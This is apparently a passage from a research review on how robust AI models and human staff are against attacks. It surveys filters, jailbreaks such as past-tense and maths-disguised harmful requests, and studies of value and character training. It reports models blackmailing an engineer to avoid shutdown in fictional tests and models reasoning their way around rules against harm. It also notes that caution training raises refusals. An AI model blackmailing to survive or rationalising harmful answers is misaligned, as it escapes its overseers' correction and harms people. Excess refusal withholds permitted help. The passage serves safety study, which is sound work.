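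A system can be robust even if the people or models in it are not. Ho and colleagues suggest that organisations may get more from technical protection than from training. For example, a password manager that fills in a password only on the correct website works against any pretext because it checks only the site's address. But it doesn't protect against malicious attachments, and an employee can still type the password by hand.

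Reporting can protect people who would have clicked. Staff at the university that Hydari and colleagues studied reported 5.6% of simulated messages, so a message sent to 1,000 people would draw about 56 reports. If some came early, the security team could remove the message before most people opened it. The reports would come too late if the first victim had already given away an important password. Ho and colleagues did not measure how quickly staff reported messages.

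Adding a safeguard to a model helps most when the two fail on different attacks. If a model complies with 10% of attacks and a filter misses 10%, only 1% will get past both if the failures are independent, but 10% will if they fail on the same attacks. Failures can overlap in practice. The past-tense attack, for example, weakened both OpenAI's o1 models and their input filters. In the worst case, an attacker needs only one input that gets past both safeguards.

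The whole-system reading has the best support of the four across people and models. It is compatible with the other three, though, because it explains where protection comes from without explaining what training teaches. It offers little reassurance about open models, because anyone running a copy can leave out the filters.

### Does training values reach further?

Some developers hope to make a model's disposition more robust by training it on values or character instead of a list of things to refuse. A model that applies a principle such as avoiding harm might recognise a harmful request even when it is disguised in a way its developers didn't anticipate. Experiments in 2025 and 2026 support this idea, but few of them involve an opponent who adapts.

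*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to stop Claude from taking harmful actions in fictional workplace dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of tests. Training on about 10,000 examples of correct behaviour in similar situations lowered this only to 15%. When the example answers also explained the ethical reasons for them, the rate fell to about 3%.

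A much smaller set of examples, less similar to the test, worked at least as well. In these, the model advised a user who faced an ethical dilemma. Training on situations close to the test improved the test results but did not reduce misbehaviour in a broader automated audit, whereas training on advice did better on the audit too. This is good evidence that teaching a model reasons can carry over further than showing it correct actions. But the quality of the answers mattered a great deal. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

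Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested a broader set of traits, including honesty, caution and openness to correction, in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026). They replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with conversations that rewarded these traits. On 44 of 53 evaluations not used in training, the model did better than one given the same amount of ordinary training. Rewarding general helpfulness in the same conversations produced no significant improvement, so the reward mattered more than the subject matter.

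The researchers also told both models to play harmful characters. When the instruction was to give bad medical advice, the ordinary model's average score on five health evaluations fell from 0.395 to 0.144. The score of the model trained for beneficial traits fell from 0.455 to 0.336, so the training more than halved the damage. Later fine-tuning on bad medical advice also did less harm to that model's behaviour outside medicine, but the researchers compared it with a model that had not had the reinforcement learning. Any long period of reinforcement learning might have given some of the same protection.

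Greater caution explains part of the improvement. Refusals rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment tests and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday conversations. But the model also scored better on 19 of 20 evaluations when the researchers counted only cases where neither model refused, so it had learned to do more than refuse. The hostile instructions were fixed, and nobody searched for ones that worked better against the trained model.

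Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) tested jailbreaks more directly in *Constitutional adapters*. They trained small add-ons on documents about a set of principles, with no harmful requests or jailbreaks in the data. The add-ons made models more resistant to jailbreaks, especially in long conversations and attacks spread over several turns. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing whether values protect against unseen attacks. But making an add-on stronger also made the model less willing to help with harmless requests, so some of the protection comes from lowering C.

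Trained character can also survive instructions to drop it. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) trained three small models to adopt personalities, such as sarcastic or caring ones, then told them to stop playing a role. The trained personalities generally survived better than ones created by written instructions or by adjusting the models' activations. The tests measured the personality shown in the answers, not whether the models refused harmful requests. One of the personalities was malicious, so the safety of a persistent character depends on what developers train into it.

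### When later training rewards the opposite

A disposition can hold against hostile prompts and still give way to a small amount of further training. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about a fictional shipping company whose dispatchers followed a charter even when it cost them money. They then trained the models on 8,192 dispatch decisions in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. When the charter and profit later conflicted, the largest model followed the charter 90% of the time.

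Replacing just 164 of those decisions with ones that favoured profit lowered the rate to 13%, though in conversation the model still endorsed the charter about as often as before. Asking a model about its values is therefore a poor test of how it will act, much as asking employees about phishing is of whether they will click.

The charter also carried over weakly to rules that the later training did not demonstrate. The largest model followed two such rules 53% of the time, versus 19% for a model that had never read about the charter. For a smaller model, the rates were 37% and 26%. These results come from a fictional trading task, but they give less reason to hope that documents about good values can replace examples of good behaviour.

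Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested trained character under stronger pressure. They taught GPT-OSS-20B a set of rules that included avoiding harm, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems. Halfway through the reinforcement learning, the models with character training gave harmful answers to 60% of new requests in that form, compared with 82% for the original model at the same stage. By the end, the rates were about the same. A model whose character training left out the rule against harm resisted about as long, so the rule itself did not cause the delay.

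Giving the models reasons for their rules made little difference. This seems to conflict with Anthropic's results, but the experiments tested different things. Kutasov and colleagues found that their improvements survived later reinforcement learning that rewarded harmless behaviour, and they don't claim that their methods would withstand rewards for breaking the rules. In the version that gave a reason, Khursheed and colleagues derived the rules from loyalty to American interests, and a different value might have worked better. Their results also come from one fairly small model and a reward designed to produce harmful answers.

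The models could still state the rule against harm, but training had taught them to read it so narrowly that it no longer covered harmful requests. Before 92% of their harmful answers, their written reasoning included an argument that the rules did not apply, for example because the request involved "just a small weapon", compared with 34% for the original model. Reminding the models of the rules did not bring their refusals back to the earlier level, which counts against the idea that they had a sound skill and merely failed to use it.
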